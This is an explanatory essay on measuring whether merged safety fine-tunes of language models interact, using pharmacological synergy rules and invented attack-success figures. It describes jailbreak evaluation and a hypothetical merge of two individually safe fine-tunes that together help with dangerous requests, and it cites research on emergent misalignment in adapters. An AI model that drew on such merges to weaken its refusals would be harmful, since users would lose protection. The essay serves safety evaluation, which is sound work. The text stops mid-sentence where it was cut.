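# Testing whether merged safety behaviors add up, reinforce or weaken one another

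## What does it mean to merge safety behaviors, and what counts as an interaction?

Model merging combines two or more neural networks into one, with no further training, by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network does. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how developers of the systems behind chatbots use merging to give one model several skills, carry abilities from one language to another, and strengthen or repair safety.

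A safety behavior is a model's tendency that is relevant to harm, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon, or holding to that refusal when a user tries a trick prompt (a "jailbreak"). Suppose one team trains a model to refuse harmful requests, a second team trains a copy of the same model to resist jailbreaks, and someone merges the two. The merged model might be about as safe as we would expect from adding the two changes together, or safer, or less safe. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they combine drugs, and before they call a pair synergistic, they specify the effect they would expect if the drugs did not interact. Papers on merging seldom specify such a baseline.

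### Fine-tunes as vectors

Fine-tuning takes a trained model, the base, and continues its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, for instance harmful requests paired with refusals. The weights shift a little. Subtract the base's weights from the fine-tuned model's, number by number, and the result is the task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ0

where θ0 stands for the weights of the base. The subtraction needs two models of identical architecture, and Song and Zheng add that all the fine-tunes in a merge must start from the same saved copy of the base. Otherwise the same position in two networks may do different jobs.

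Many fine-tunes use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, P and Q, for each weight matrix it modifies. The product PQ is the change to that matrix. A square matrix of 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while at rank 16 (P has 16 columns and Q has 16 rows) the two thin matrices have about 131,000 between them. The thin matrices make up an adapter, and its products PQ, taken together, are the task vector. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, work only with merges that combine the changes from two adapters, A and B, and leave the base as it was. These merges add the products PQ. Summing the P's and the Q's separately and then multiplying would also introduce the cross terms P(A)Q(B) and P(B)Q(A), which belong to neither fine-tune.

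### Adding and averaging

With two fine-tunes, A and B, the basic merge rule is

θ(a,b) = θ0 + aτA + bτB

The merge coefficients a and b act as doses. Setting a = 0 leaves A out, a = 1 adds it at its trained strength, and a = ½ adds it at half that strength.

Papers use different coefficients when they merge task vectors. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, set every coefficient to 1 when they add task vectors, even when they merge twelve fine-tunes. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, give each of their two safety fine-tunes a weight of one half throughout. This is the same as averaging the two fine-tuned models, since ½(θ0 + τA) + ½(θ0 + τB) = θ0 + ½τA + ½τB. The average moves the base model in the same direction as the full-strength sum, but half as far. If a behavior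 survives in one paper's merge and vanishes in another's, the different coefficients may be the only reason.

A third habit is to vary the mix of the two models while keeping a + b = 1. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adds less-resourced languages to a general model, calls this a "one-dimensional slice" of the two-coefficient rule. The slice is useful for finding a good compromise but poor for detecting interactions, because raising B always lowers A, and the slice includes neither the base model nor A alone at half strength. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) instead varies the two coefficients independently, testing seven values of each from 0 to 1.2, or 49 models per pair.

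### SLERP, TIES and DARE

Three other recipes turn up constantly in this literature.

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model's weights to the other's along the arc of a sphere instead of a straight line, so that the weights don't shrink in overall size. When two fine-tunes have barely moved from a shared base, the arc and the line almost coincide. Choudhary and colleagues got nearly identical models from SLERP and linear interpolation in their merges.

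TIES first trims each task vector by setting all but its largest changes to zero. For each weight, it then chooses a positive or negative sign by vote and averages only the changes with that sign. This is meant to stop opposite changes from cancelling.

DARE deletes a randomly chosen fraction p of the changes in a task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining 10% by ten, which keeps the expected total the same. Because the deletion is random, two runs with the same settings produce different models.

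*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi et al., 2026) describes plain addition, TIES and DARE with one formula, θ0 + Σ λf(τ), where λ is the coefficient and f is whatever the method does to a task vector before adding it. For TIES, f also depends on the other task vectors, because the vote uses all of them together. What remains of A therefore depends on B before the model processes any prompt. In plain addition, aτA is the same list of numbers whatever B is, so any interaction must arise in how the network turns weights into behavior. The definitions below are for plain addition and averaging.

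### What to measure

The most direct safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Another is the attack success rate, which Ma and colleagues define as the fraction of harmful behaviors for which the model gives a compliant, harmful response. The two need not sum to 100%, because a model that responds incoherently has neither refused nor helped. The attack success rate also depends on the type of attack and on who or what judges the responses. The attack may be a fixed list of plain requests or a search that keeps rewording a prompt until it works, and a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. Ma and colleagues use two classifier models as judges and count an attack as successful only when both label the response unsafe.

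Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Choudhary and colleagues instead report the share that the model answers. This measure is needed because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

Capability is the model's skill at ordinary work, usually measured by a test of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. A merge can damage a model so badly that it does nothing well, including carrying out harmful requests. Ma and colleagues therefore report a capability score beside every safety score, so that readers can see when a model appears safe because the merge damaged it.

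### Four models and one contrast

Choose one measure and write Y(a,b) for the score on it when A is in at coefficient a and B at coefficient b. Four models then matter: the base, Y(0,0); A alone, Y(a,0); B alone, Y(0,b); and the merge, Y(a,b). The interaction contrast is

Y(a,b) − Y(a,0) − Y(0,b) + Y(0,0)

which is the effect of adding B when A is already there, minus the effect of adding B to the bare base. If B does the same thing in both places, the contrast is zero and the effects add.

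The meaning of the contrast's sign depends on the measure. For two protective fine-tunes, a positive contrast in refusal means that merging them gives more protection than the sum of their separate effects. If the measure is attack success rate, a positive contrast means less protection than the sum, because lower rates are better.

All four cells are necessary to identify an interaction. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a study of defenses around language-model applications, switches defenses one at a time and notes that this design credits each defense with its own contribution but cannot separate interactions from effects that simply add. Testing every combination of k components requires 2^k models, so two fine-tunes need four models and five need thirty-two.

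### Side effect, dilution, interaction

People usually say "interference" when a merged model performs worse than hoped, but the word covers three different things. To separate them, suppose fine-tune A teaches refusal and fine-tune B teaches a cheerful customer-service manner unrelated to safety. The two are merged by averaging, and the measure is attack success rate.

| Model | a | b | Attack success rate (invented) |
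|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| A at full strength | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| A at half strength | ½ | 0 | 22% |
| B at half strength | 0 | ½ | 43% |
| Average of A and B | ½ | ½ | 33% |

Comparing the average (33%) with the original refusal model (10%) suggests that merging reduced safety by 23 points. The other rows show what accounts for the difference.

- Dilution is the loss that comes from scaling down A's own task vector. Half of A, with no partner at all, already lets attack success rise from 10% to 22%. That is 12 points, and B had no part in it.
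- B's side effect is what B does to safety by itself. Half of B on the bare base moves attack success from 40% to 43%, so customer-service training makes the model slightly more compliant with everyone. That is 3 points.
- The interaction is what remains: 33 − 22 − 43 + 40 = 8 points. Half of A and half of B should have given 25% if their effects added, and the merge gave 33%.

The three parts sum to 23, and they always will, because

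Y(½,½) − Y(1,0) = [Y(½,0) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(0,½) − Y(0,0)] + interaction contrast

is an identity. (If B were also a safety fine-tune, the middle bracket would be its intended effect and not a side effect, but the arithmetic would not change.) The single-component models in the contrast have to use the same coefficients as the merge. Put the full-strength A model in place of the half-strength one and the 12 points of dilution end up in the contrast, where they look like antagonism.

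Published papers don't always keep these effects separate. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) studies whether a defense against one risk changes a model's exposure to others, and calls that an interaction between risks. Here it counts as a side effect, because one defense alone produces it. Zhou and Rodolà track dilution by mixing adapter A at weight 1 − λ with a second adapter, rescaled to the same size, at weight λ. As a control, they also use a random adapter as the partner. This is close to scaling A down with no partner, though even random changes can disturb a network. Song and Zheng propose an interference metric that subtracts the score of A merged alone from the score of A merged with B. This difference, Y(a,b) − Y(a,0), equals B's own effect plus the interaction contrast. In the example, the metric gives 11 points, 3 of which B would have caused without A.

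Papers use the favorable terms just as loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) merges models trained for different measures of how faithfully they explain themselves, finds that the merges generally beat the individual models, and takes this as a sign of "synergistic interactions". Hitit and colleagues use "constructive interference" for a merged model that outperforms its components. Beating both parents is useful, but it is a weaker property than synergy. Suppose the base refuses 40% of harmful requests, A 60%, B 65% and their full-strength merge 70% (invented numbers again). The merge beats both parents but falls 15 points short of the 85% expected if the gains from A and B simply added up.

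### Why testing the parts is not enough

Three of the four cells come from models with at most one fine-tune, and testing those models cannot determine the value of the fourth cell. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may show unsafe behaviors that none of their components had, and that nobody can test a model on every possible input. They cite no case of such behaviors emerging from a merge.

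It is easy to imagine two fine-tunes that are safe separately but unsafe when merged. Suppose fine-tune A makes a model more likely to play along with fictional framings, and fine-tune B gives it detailed knowledge of chemistry. When asked for dangerous instructions inside a story, the A model agrees but writes something useless, while the B model could answer but refuses. Each has an attack success rate of 1%, the same as the base model. The merged model plays along and has the knowledge to answer, so its rate is 30%. The whole 29-point rise comes from the interaction, so each fine-tune would pass a safety review on its own, with no side effect to warn of the risk.

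Pharmacology has tools for measuring how often merged safety behaviors interact. Bliss's rule treats two components as independent chances of success, and Loewe's treats one as a substitute dose of the other. A search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no study that applies either rule to merged safety fine-tunes.

The closest match is the work of Zhu and colleagues, who merge adapters for safety, code, mathematics and other tasks. Their no-interaction prediction uses the same cells as the contrast above, but in logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of one) before converting them into probabilities. They add the logits with A alone to the logits with B alone and subtract the logits of the base. They then measure how far the merged model's actual probabilities are from the predicted ones. This is a proper test of additivity, but the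 distance doesn't show whether a merge is safer or less safe than predicted, and the main version of the test covers only the first token of the response. Zhu and colleagues caution that including a safety-trained adapter in a merge does not establish how the merged model will respond to harmful requests or how often it will refuse requests it should answer.

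## What should the merged model score if the two fine-tunes act independently?

The logit sum that Zhu and colleagues use is one of several ways to predict the merged model's score if the fine-tunes don't interact. Suppose a base model fulfils 40% of harmful requests. Fine-tune A alone lowers this attack success rate to 20%, fine-tune B alone lowers it to 10%, and merging the two at the same coefficients lowers it to 8%. (All the percentages for fine-tunes here are invented.) Whether 8% is better or worse than expected can depend on which prediction is used.

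Four rules predict the merged model's score from just three scores: the base model's, A's alone and B's alone. *Null reference models*, a set of online notes on drug-combination methods, lists simple addition, best-single and Bliss as "effect-based" rules. Rules outside that group, such as Loewe's, also require data on how each drug's effect changes with its dose. The fourth rule, adding log-odds, comes from the statistics of yes-or-no outcomes.

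### Simple addition

Setting the interaction contrast to zero gives the prediction

Y(a,0) + Y(0,b) − Y(0,0)

Fine-tune A lowered the base model's score of 40% by 20 points and B lowered it by 30, so adding the effects predicts a 50-point drop and an impossible score of −10%. Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif (2017), in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, show the same problem with two drugs that each kill 60% of cells, since adding the effects gives 120%.

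A prediction below zero also makes the test useless, because every possible result counts as antagonism. Even a merge that fulfils no harmful requests is 10 points above the predicted −10%. The observed 8% gives an interaction contrast of 8 − 20 − 10 + 40 = 18 points, in the unsafe direction.

Suppose the base model fulfils 40 of 100 harmful requests, and A blocks 20 of those 40 while B blocks 30. The points add up if the merged model blocks every request that either fine-tune blocks alone and no request is blocked by both. But 20 and 30 sum to 50, and there are only 40 requests to block, so A and B must both block at least ten of the same ones.

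Simple addition works better when effects are small. If A cut attack success from 40% to 38% and B cut it from 40% to 37%, simple addition would predict 35.0% for the merged model, Bliss 35.2% and log-odds 35.1%, so the choice of rule would hardly matter. Simple addition also suits measures that are not percentages, such as an average harmfulness rating, as long as the scores stay away from the ends of the scale.

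### The better component alone

For attack success, the best-single prediction is the lower of the two scores, min(Y(a,0), Y(0,b)), which here is 10%. For refusal, it is the higher of the two. The prediction holds if the weaker fine-tune adds nothing to the stronger one, as would happen if A blocked only requests that B also blocks. The observed attack success is 8%, 2 points lower than predicted.

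Pharmacologists disagree about whether the best-single rule is a sensible standard for synergy. Elton and Estep (2026), in *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery*, think it is not. In their example, one drug achieves 40% inhibition and another 30%. Acting independently, the pair should reach 58%, yet the rule labels that result synergistic because 58 is more than 40. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, instead use the rule as the threshold below which a combination is antagonistic, arguing that most people would infer antagonism when a combination does less than one of its ingredients.

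Both positions make sense for merging. Scoring higher than the better component isn't enough to show synergy, but if the merged model doesn't score higher, there is no safety reason to merge. For that decision, the right comparison is with A and B at full strength, not at the merge's own coefficients, because a developer could release the full-strength models instead.

### Bliss: two independent chances to block

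In 1939 the biometrician C. I. Bliss considered an organism exposed to two poisons that damage different vital systems. If the poisons act independently, the organism's chance of surviving both is the product of its chances of surviving each one. For safety fine-tunes, a harmful request takes the place of the organism, and it "survives" fine-tune A if the model with A still fulfils it.

The calculation starts with the 40 requests in 100 that the base model fulfils, and excludes the other 60 because the base model already refuses them.

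1. With A alone, 20 of the 40 get through. A's surviving fraction is 20/40 = 0.5.
2. With B alone, 10 of the 40 get through. B's surviving fraction is 10/40 = 0.25.
3. If a request that gets past A is no more and no less likely than any other to get past B, the fraction that gets past both is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
4. The merge should therefore fulfil 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05, or 5%, of all the requests.

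In general the prediction is

Y(0,0) × [Y(a,0)/Y(0,0)] × [Y(0,b)/Y(0,0)] = Y(a,0) × Y(0,b) / Y(0,0)

Pharmacology papers usually write the rule in terms of the fraction stopped, e, instead of the fraction surviving:

e(AB) = e(A) + e(B) − e(A)e(B)

A stops 0.5 of the attacks that work on the base and B stops 0.75, so together they should stop 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.875, which again leaves 5% of all attacks succeeding. The 0.375 is the product of 0.5 and 0.75, the share that both fine-tunes would block, and it is subtracted because addition counts that share twice.

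Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log s(AB) = log s(A) + log s(B)

where s is a surviving fraction. Bliss is therefore simple addition after all, carried out on the logarithms of surviving fractions. Base-2 logarithms make this easy to see, because they count halvings. A halves attack success once (40 to 20) and B halves it twice (40 to 20 to 10), so the merge should halve it three times, from 40 to 20 to 10 to 5. The merge that scored 8% managed only about 2.3 halvings. The interaction contrast, computed on the base-2 logarithms of the four scores, is the shortfall of about 0.7.

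Dividing by the base's score is easy to forget, because drug studies often don't need the step. Wooten, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics*, multiply two survival probabilities, with untreated cells set at 100%. A base model that already refuses 60% of harmful requests starts with an attack success rate of 40%, not 100%. Multiplying the raw attack success rates gives 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, which counts the base's refusals as effects of both A and B. A merge that scored 3% would then look antagonistic, although it does better than the correct prediction of 5%.

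The rule fits best when the two fine-tunes work at different stages. Elton and Estep describe a drug that blocks one step of a virus's life cycle half the time and a second drug that blocks a later step half the time. Together they should stop the virus 75% of the time. Similarly, one fine-tune might teach a model to recognize disguised harmful requests and another might teach it to break off when its own answer starts to turn harmful, so a request has to get past both. The rule fits poorly when two refusal fine-tunes are trained on nearly the same examples, because they will probably miss the same requests. Loewe's rule is the usual alternative for components that do the same job. Independence can also fail because some prompts are harder than others for every model.

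Tang and colleagues caution against choosing a rule based on how the drugs are assumed to work. They write that little is known about whether drugs that act through separate pathways follow Bliss, and they would use the rules to pick out pairs for closer study. The caution applies at least as much to fine-tunes, since researchers rarely know which internal mechanism a fine-tune has changed.

Wooten and colleagues raise a different objection, that Bliss is biased against moderately effective drugs. Under Bliss, two drugs that each stop 50% should stop 75% together, a gain of 25 points over either alone. Two that each stop 90% should stop 99%, and two that each stop 10% should stop 19%, a gain of only 9 points in both cases. In a large set of anticancer combinations, Wooten and colleagues found that Bliss scores tended toward antagonism when both drugs were moderately effective. "Bias" may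 be too strong a word, because two independent drugs would gain those 25 points. But pairs that aren't independent can fall further short of the expected gain when both drugs are moderately effective, so Bliss scores from fine-tunes of very different strengths are hard to compare.

### Adding log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). Writing logit(p) for the logarithm of the odds, the last rule is

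logit Y(a,b) = logit Y(a,0) + logit Y(0,b) − logit Y(0,0)

The base fulfils 40 requests for every 60 it doesn't, so its odds are 2/3. A's odds are 20/80 = 1/4 and B's are 10/90 = 1/9. Compared with the base, A multiplies the odds by 3/8 and B multiplies them by 1/6. With both in place, the odds should be 2/3 × 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/24, so the merged model should fulfil 1 request in 25, or 4%.

Adding log-odds assumes that the model has a single underlying tendency to comply and that each fine-tune shifts it by a fixed amount, wherever it starts. That seems reasonable if both fine-tunes strengthen a general tendency to refuse, rather than act as two separate checks. The rule is also linked to the test by Zhu and colleagues. If a model could open its response with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, the log-odds would be the difference between their logits, so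 adding logits would be the same as adding log-odds. This holds for one prompt at a time, and a rate averaged over many prompts need not follow the rule even if each prompt does.

The log-odds prediction always lies between 0% and 100%, and it doesn't depend on which outcome is counted. Suppose every response is either a refusal or a harmful answer, so that the refusal rates are 60%, 80% and 90%. The log-odds prediction for refusal is 96%, which matches 4% attack success. Applying the Bliss multiplication to the refusal rates gives 80 × 90 / 60 = 120%. Bliss works only on the outcome that requires getting past both components, which for protective fine-tunes is a successful attack.

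Both rules can fail when a model fulfils none of the test requests and so scores zero. The logarithm of its score is then undefined, and if that model is the base, the Bliss formula divides by zero.

When attack success is low, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the Bliss and log-odds rules give nearly the same prediction. With the base at 4%, A at 2% and B at 1%, both predict about 0.5% for the merge. The rules diverge under strong attacks. If a jailbreak succeeds 90% of the time on the base and 60% of the time on either fine-tune, Bliss predicts 40% for the merge, simple addition 30% and log-odds 20%. A merge that scores 30% is then synergistic by Bliss, antagonistic by log-odds and additive by simple addition.

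### One result, several verdicts

The original merge, at 8%, fares no better.

| Rule | Assumption | Predicted attack success | An observed 8% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | A and B never block the same request | −10% | antagonistic |
| Best-single | The weaker fine-tune adds nothing to the stronger | 10% | synergistic |
| Bliss | A and B overlap only as much as chance would produce | 5% | antagonistic |
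| Log-odds | Each multiplies the odds of compliance by a fixed factor | 4% | antagonistic |

Tang and colleagues would probably add another label, "non-interacting", which they propose for a combination whose effect lies above the best single drug's but below the predictions of both Bliss and Loewe. The merge stops 80% of the attacks that work on the base, against 75% for B alone and 87.5% predicted by Bliss, so the label would fit unless Loewe's prediction were below 80%. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from "synergy" unless the report also names the reference model and gives the observed and predicted attack success rates, as in "Bliss antagonism: 8% observed, 5% predicted".

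None of these labels changes how safe the merged model is. Its attack success rate of 8% is the lowest of the four models, so a developer who cared only about that score would choose it. Similarly, in oncology, *Rethinking the role of synergy calculations in the next century* (Meyer, Dai and colleagues, 2026) concludes from theory, public data and the literature that a drug combination's clinical success depends mainly on its activity, not its synergy, and that antagonistic combinations can improve outcomes.

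### How pharmacologists learned to name the rule

Boedeker and Backhaus, in *The scientific assessment of combined effects of risk factors*, trace the theory of combined effects to two separate origins, the biometrician Bliss and the pharmacologist Loewe. Loewe's followers hold that a drug cannot interact with itself, and they object that Bliss's standard fails this test. *Bliss and Loewe interaction analyses of clinically relevant drug combinations* notes that a drug mixed with a diluted version of itself can count as synergistic under Bliss's standard. According to a project summary from IUPAC, the international chemistry union, most clinical researchers preferred Loewe's standard, and a smaller number favored alternatives, notably Bliss's.

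A working group met in Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992 to settle the matter. It accepted both definitions and asked authors to write "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy" instead of just "synergy". Tang and colleagues consider this a useful compromise, but one that gave researchers no guidance on which rule to pick. Wooten and colleagues write that the group failed to reach a consensus.

Not all researchers adopted the habit of stating which definition they use. *Analysis of drug combinations*, a later review of methods, reports that most studies use "synergy" without properly understanding the concept or the methods needed to evaluate it. The names of the definitions can also be confusing, so it is safer to give the formula. Roell and colleagues list "response addition" and "effect addition" as synonyms for Bliss independence, but both phrases sound like simple addition, and *Null reference models*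 lists "response additivity" as a separate rule.

Tang and colleagues also describe a tendency to favor whichever rule predicts the smaller combined effect, because a low prediction makes synergy easier to find. Anyone who chose a rule after seeing the 8% merge result could do the same by picking best-single. *Network Pharmacology of Natural Products from Computational Prediction to Experimental Validation* accepts a claim of synergy only when the effect exceeds the prediction of a reference model specified in advance. Many drug studies instead calculate every available measure, but Wooten and colleagues point out that this leaves no basis for choosing when the measures conflict. A sensible policy for merging studies is to commit to one main rule before testing the merge and to publish the four raw scores so that others can apply the other rules.

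### When the fine-tunes pull in opposite directions

A and B both lower attack success. Suppose we replace B with C, a helpfulness fine-tune that raises attack success from 40% to 60%, and merge C with A, which still lowers it from 40% to 20%.

Best-single doesn't work here because it predicts 20%, so any harm from C would count as an interaction, even when C's side effect on the bare base accounts for all of it. Simple addition predicts 20 + 60 − 40 = 40%, and adding log-odds predicts 36%. Both formulas work whether a fine-tune raises or lowers the score.

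The Bliss formula gives 20 × 60 / 40 = 30%, but the reasoning behind it has gone. C's "surviving fraction" is 60/40 = 1.5, and no probability can exceed 1. To rebuild the argument, treat C as something that opens requests the base refuses. It opens 20 of those 60, or one in three, while A blocks half of whatever the model would otherwise fulfil. The answer then depends on which of them acts last:

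- If A acts last, C first raises attack success to 60% and A halves it to 30%.
- If C acts last, A first cuts attack success to 20%, and C then opens a third of the 80% that the model now refuses, for a total of about 47%.

Merging adds both task vectors to the weights at once, so neither A nor C comes last. If "synergy" means more protection than predicted, a merge that scored 40% would be antagonistic on one version of the independence argument and synergistic on the other. For opposed fine-tunes, reporting the prediction, the score and the direction of the difference is clearer than using either word.

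### When a fine-tune does nothing alone

Pharmacologists often call it "potentiation" when one drug has no effect of its own but makes another work better. Roell and colleagues write this as 1 + 0 = 2. When neither drug works alone but the pair does (0 + 0 = 1), it is called "coalism".

Suppose fine-tune D trains a model to restate each request in plain language before responding. D doesn't teach refusal, so attack success stays at 40%. When D is merged with B, however, the restatements expose disguised requests that B would otherwise have missed, and attack success falls to 4% instead of B's usual 10%. All four rules predict 10% for this merge, because a component that has no effect alone changes none of the formulas. In one respect, this makes potentiation the easiest kind of interaction to recognize, since switching rules can't make it disappear. The same is true of the earlier example,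 in which a taste for fiction and a knowledge of chemistry, each harmless alone, raised attack success from 1% to 30% when every rule predicts 1%.

The rules don't show what form the interaction takes. D blocks nothing, so it doesn't fit a model of two independent chances to block a request. The contrast also has the same value whether D strengthens B or B somehow gives D a protective effect. Drugs can even affect each other in opposite ways. Wooten and colleagues report that in one strain of the malaria parasite, mefloquine makes halofantrine more potent while halofantrine makes mefloquine less potent. They could separate the two effects only by fitting a model to many combinations of doses. Doing the same for merged fine-tunes would mean varying both coefficients.

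A fine-tune with no measured effect may also have changed the model's behavior. Suppose a fine-tune blocks ten of the 40 requests the base fulfils and opens ten others that the base refused. Its attack success rate is still 40%, so every rule treats it as inert. Suppose also that, when it is merged with B, a quarter of the 30 remaining original requests get through but none of the ten new ones do. The merge scores 7.5% against a prediction of 10%, which looks like potentiation. But B has treated the original requests as independence would predict, and the gap arises because it blocks all the new ones. Detecting this requires a record of which requests each model fulfilled.

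## What if both fine-tunes do the same job?

When two fine-tunes miss mostly the same requests, it may be more realistic to treat them as interchangeable than as independent, so that some amount of B can replace some amount of A. The pharmacologist Siegfried Walter Loewe built a rule on this idea in 1926. In *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) trace the idea to Wilhelm Frei, who had worked through an example more than ten years earlier. If five sixths of a dose of drug A is combined with one sixth of an equally effective dose of drug B, the sixth of B might replace the missing sixth of A and restore the full effect, as Loewe's rule assumes. Or the separate effects of the two partial doses might simply add up, which can give a different total.

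### Equal effects and the combination index

Choose a level of effect E, such as refusing 80% of harmful requests. Let A_E be the coefficient at which A alone reaches E, and B_E the coefficient at which B alone reaches it. By Loewe's rule, a merge at coefficients a and b should also reach E when

a/A_E + b/B_E = 1

A merge that uses 30% of the amount of A that would be enough alone therefore needs 70% of the amount of B that would be enough alone. Elton and Estep give the equivalent rule for drugs: if two drugs each achieve a 50% effect at some dose, half of one dose plus half of the other should also achieve 50%.

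Suppose A alone reaches 80% refusal at a coefficient of 1.0 and B alone reaches it at 0.8. (The percentages and coefficients for fine-tunes in this section are invented unless a source is named.) With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, the merges that should reach 80% refusal lie on the straight line from (1.0, 0) to (0, 0.8). Pharmacologists call this line an isobole, a line of equal effect.

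Now suppose the merge actually reaches 80% at (0.4, 0.3). With a at 0.4, the isobole calls for b = 0.48, so the merge needed less B than predicted. Putting the coefficients into the equation gives

0.4/1.0 + 0.3/0.8 = 0.4 + 0.375 = 0.775

This sum is the combination index. A value below 1 means Loewe synergy, and a value above 1 means Loewe antagonism. Here the merge needed 22.5% less of each fine-tune than the rule predicts for a merge in the same proportions.

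Tang and colleagues object that an index like this doesn't show how much extra effect the synergy produces. That is easy to calculate if B's potency relative to A is the same at every level of effect. In the example, B is 1.25 times as potent as A (1.0/0.8), so 0.3 of B is equivalent to 0.375 of A, and the whole merge is equivalent to A alone at 0.775. If A alone refuses 66% at that coefficient, the result is Loewe synergy, with 80% refusal observed and 66% predicted.

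The index compares coefficients that produce equal effects, so its value is the same whether refusal is expressed as a percentage or as log-odds. The base model's score also doesn't need to be handled separately, because both curves start from it.

For averages, Loewe's rule can sometimes identify synergy or antagonism without any curves. *Mathematical Properties of Incremental Effect Additivity and Other Synergy Theories* (Hanin, Xie and Sachs, 2021) proves that the Loewe prediction for a mixture lies between the effects of each component alone at the same total dose. The coefficients of an average sum to 1, so its predicted score lies between those of the two full-strength parents. If both parents refuse 80%, the average should also refuse 80%. As long as each fine-tune's effect keeps increasing with its coefficient, an average that scores above both parents shows Loewe synergy, and one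 that scores below both shows Loewe antagonism. For a full-strength sum, scoring above both parents is not enough to show synergy.

### Merging a fine-tune with itself

The main argument for Loewe's rule is that nothing should interact with itself. For task vectors, the argument is exact:

θ0 + ½τ + ½τ = θ0 + τ

Adding a fine-tune twice at half strength gives the same weights as adding it once at full strength, and therefore the same model. Loewe's rule predicts this, because A_E and B_E are equal and the two half-strength doses add up to one full-strength dose.

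Bliss's rule can make a fine-tune appear to interact with itself. Suppose that, of the attacks that work on the base model, a fine-tune blocks 20% at half strength and 80% at full strength. Bliss predicts that merging two half-strength copies will block 36% (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04). But that merge is the full-strength fine-tune, which blocks 80%, so the fine-tune appears to have 44 points of synergy with itself. If it instead blocked 60% at half strength and 70% at full strength, Bliss would predict 84% for the merge, and the shortfall would look like antagonism.

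Each rule based on scores alone passes the test for one shape of curve. Simple addition passes if the curve is a straight line. Bliss passes if every equal step in the coefficient blocks the same fraction of the remaining attacks, for instance a total of 50% at half strength and 75% at full strength. The log-odds rule passes if every equal step shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

Real curves can be far from these shapes. Zhou and Rodolà took an adapter that causes emergent misalignment (broad harmful behavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples) and diluted it with a benign adapter on the model Qwen2.5-14B. At 90% strength the model kept 78% of its original misalignment, at 70% strength it kept 37%, and at half strength only 1%. The benign partner may have caused part of the drop. Taking the figures at face value, Bliss would predict that two half-strength copies produce about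 2% of the full effect, whereas a self-merge would restore all of it. (This calculation is not in the paper, which does report that a second misaligned adapter, used as the partner, preserved most of the behavior.)

Nyhoegen and colleagues don't think the self-merge argument settles which rule to use. Bliss proposed independence for poisons that act in different ways, and described a separate "similar joint action" for poisons that share a target. Independence therefore doesn't cover a drug combined with itself, and its failure there shows only that the rule was misapplied.

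Wooten and colleagues also argue that passing the test creates a bias of its own. If a molecule shuts down only when a drug fills all three of its binding sites, two half doses of the same drug can together fill them. Two different drugs might leave the molecule with a mixed set that doesn't shut it down, but Loewe's rule still predicts the same result. The rule is therefore biased toward finding antagonism for drugs with steep dose-response curves and, by similar reasoning, synergy for drugs with shallow ones.

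The same could happen with fine-tunes. If A and B strengthen the same internal tendency to refuse, the two at half strength may together be enough to make the model refuse. If they act on different mechanisms, each may be slightly too weak to cause a refusal. The merge would then show Loewe antagonism, although neither fine-tune obstructed the other. But the self-merge argument still helps prevent a common mistake in interpreting Bliss synergy. When two steep refusal fine-tunes show it, the extra protection may come just from more refusal training, and A alone at a higher coefficient might provide it too.

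### Why a retrained copy tells us more

Toxicologists sometimes test a substance in combination with itself. In *Defining an additivity framework for mixture research in inducible whole-cell biosensors*, Martin-Betancor, Ritz and colleagues (2015) used bacteria engineered to glow in the presence of metals. They mixed zinc with zinc, cadmium with cadmium and copper with copper, and the signals matched their version of Loewe's rule almost perfectly. An exact self-merge of a network, however, can't show how networks combine, because its weights are arithmetically identical to the original's. It tests only the merging code and the noise in the evaluation.

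A more informative control is to train A again on the same examples, with a different random starting point for the adapter and a different order of examples, and then merge the two copies. Their task vectors will differ even though both learned the same behavior. If each copy refuses 80% at full strength, Loewe predicts 80% for their average. If the average refuses only 74%, the 6-point shortfall can't come from a conflict between two behaviors. If the average of A and a different refusal fine-tune also falls about 6 points below its Loewe prediction, there is no reason to attribute that shortfall to the content of the other fine-tune.

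The retrained copy also catches a coding error that an exact self-merge would miss: averaging the thin matrices of two LoRA adapters instead of their products. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) notes that the two operations agree only in special cases, such as when the adapters share the same matrices. Exact copies share them, so the error doesn't change the result. Adapters trained separately can have differently oriented matrices, and *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) warns that these can cancel when averaged directly. In the extreme case, one adapter holds P and Q while the other holds −P and −Q. Both make the same change, PQ, but the averaged matrices are all zeros, so the merged model is just the base model.

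### Separating potency from maximum effect

B could help A in two ways that Loewe's index doesn't distinguish. It might make A more potent, so that a smaller coefficient produces the same refusal rate. Or it might raise the maximum effect, so that the merge refuses more requests than A alone could at any coefficient.

Yadav, Wennerberg and colleagues (2015), in *Searching for Drug Synergy in Complex Dose–Response Landscapes*, introduced a method called zero interaction potency (ZIP), which looks for shifts in potency. Applied to merging, it would work as follows:

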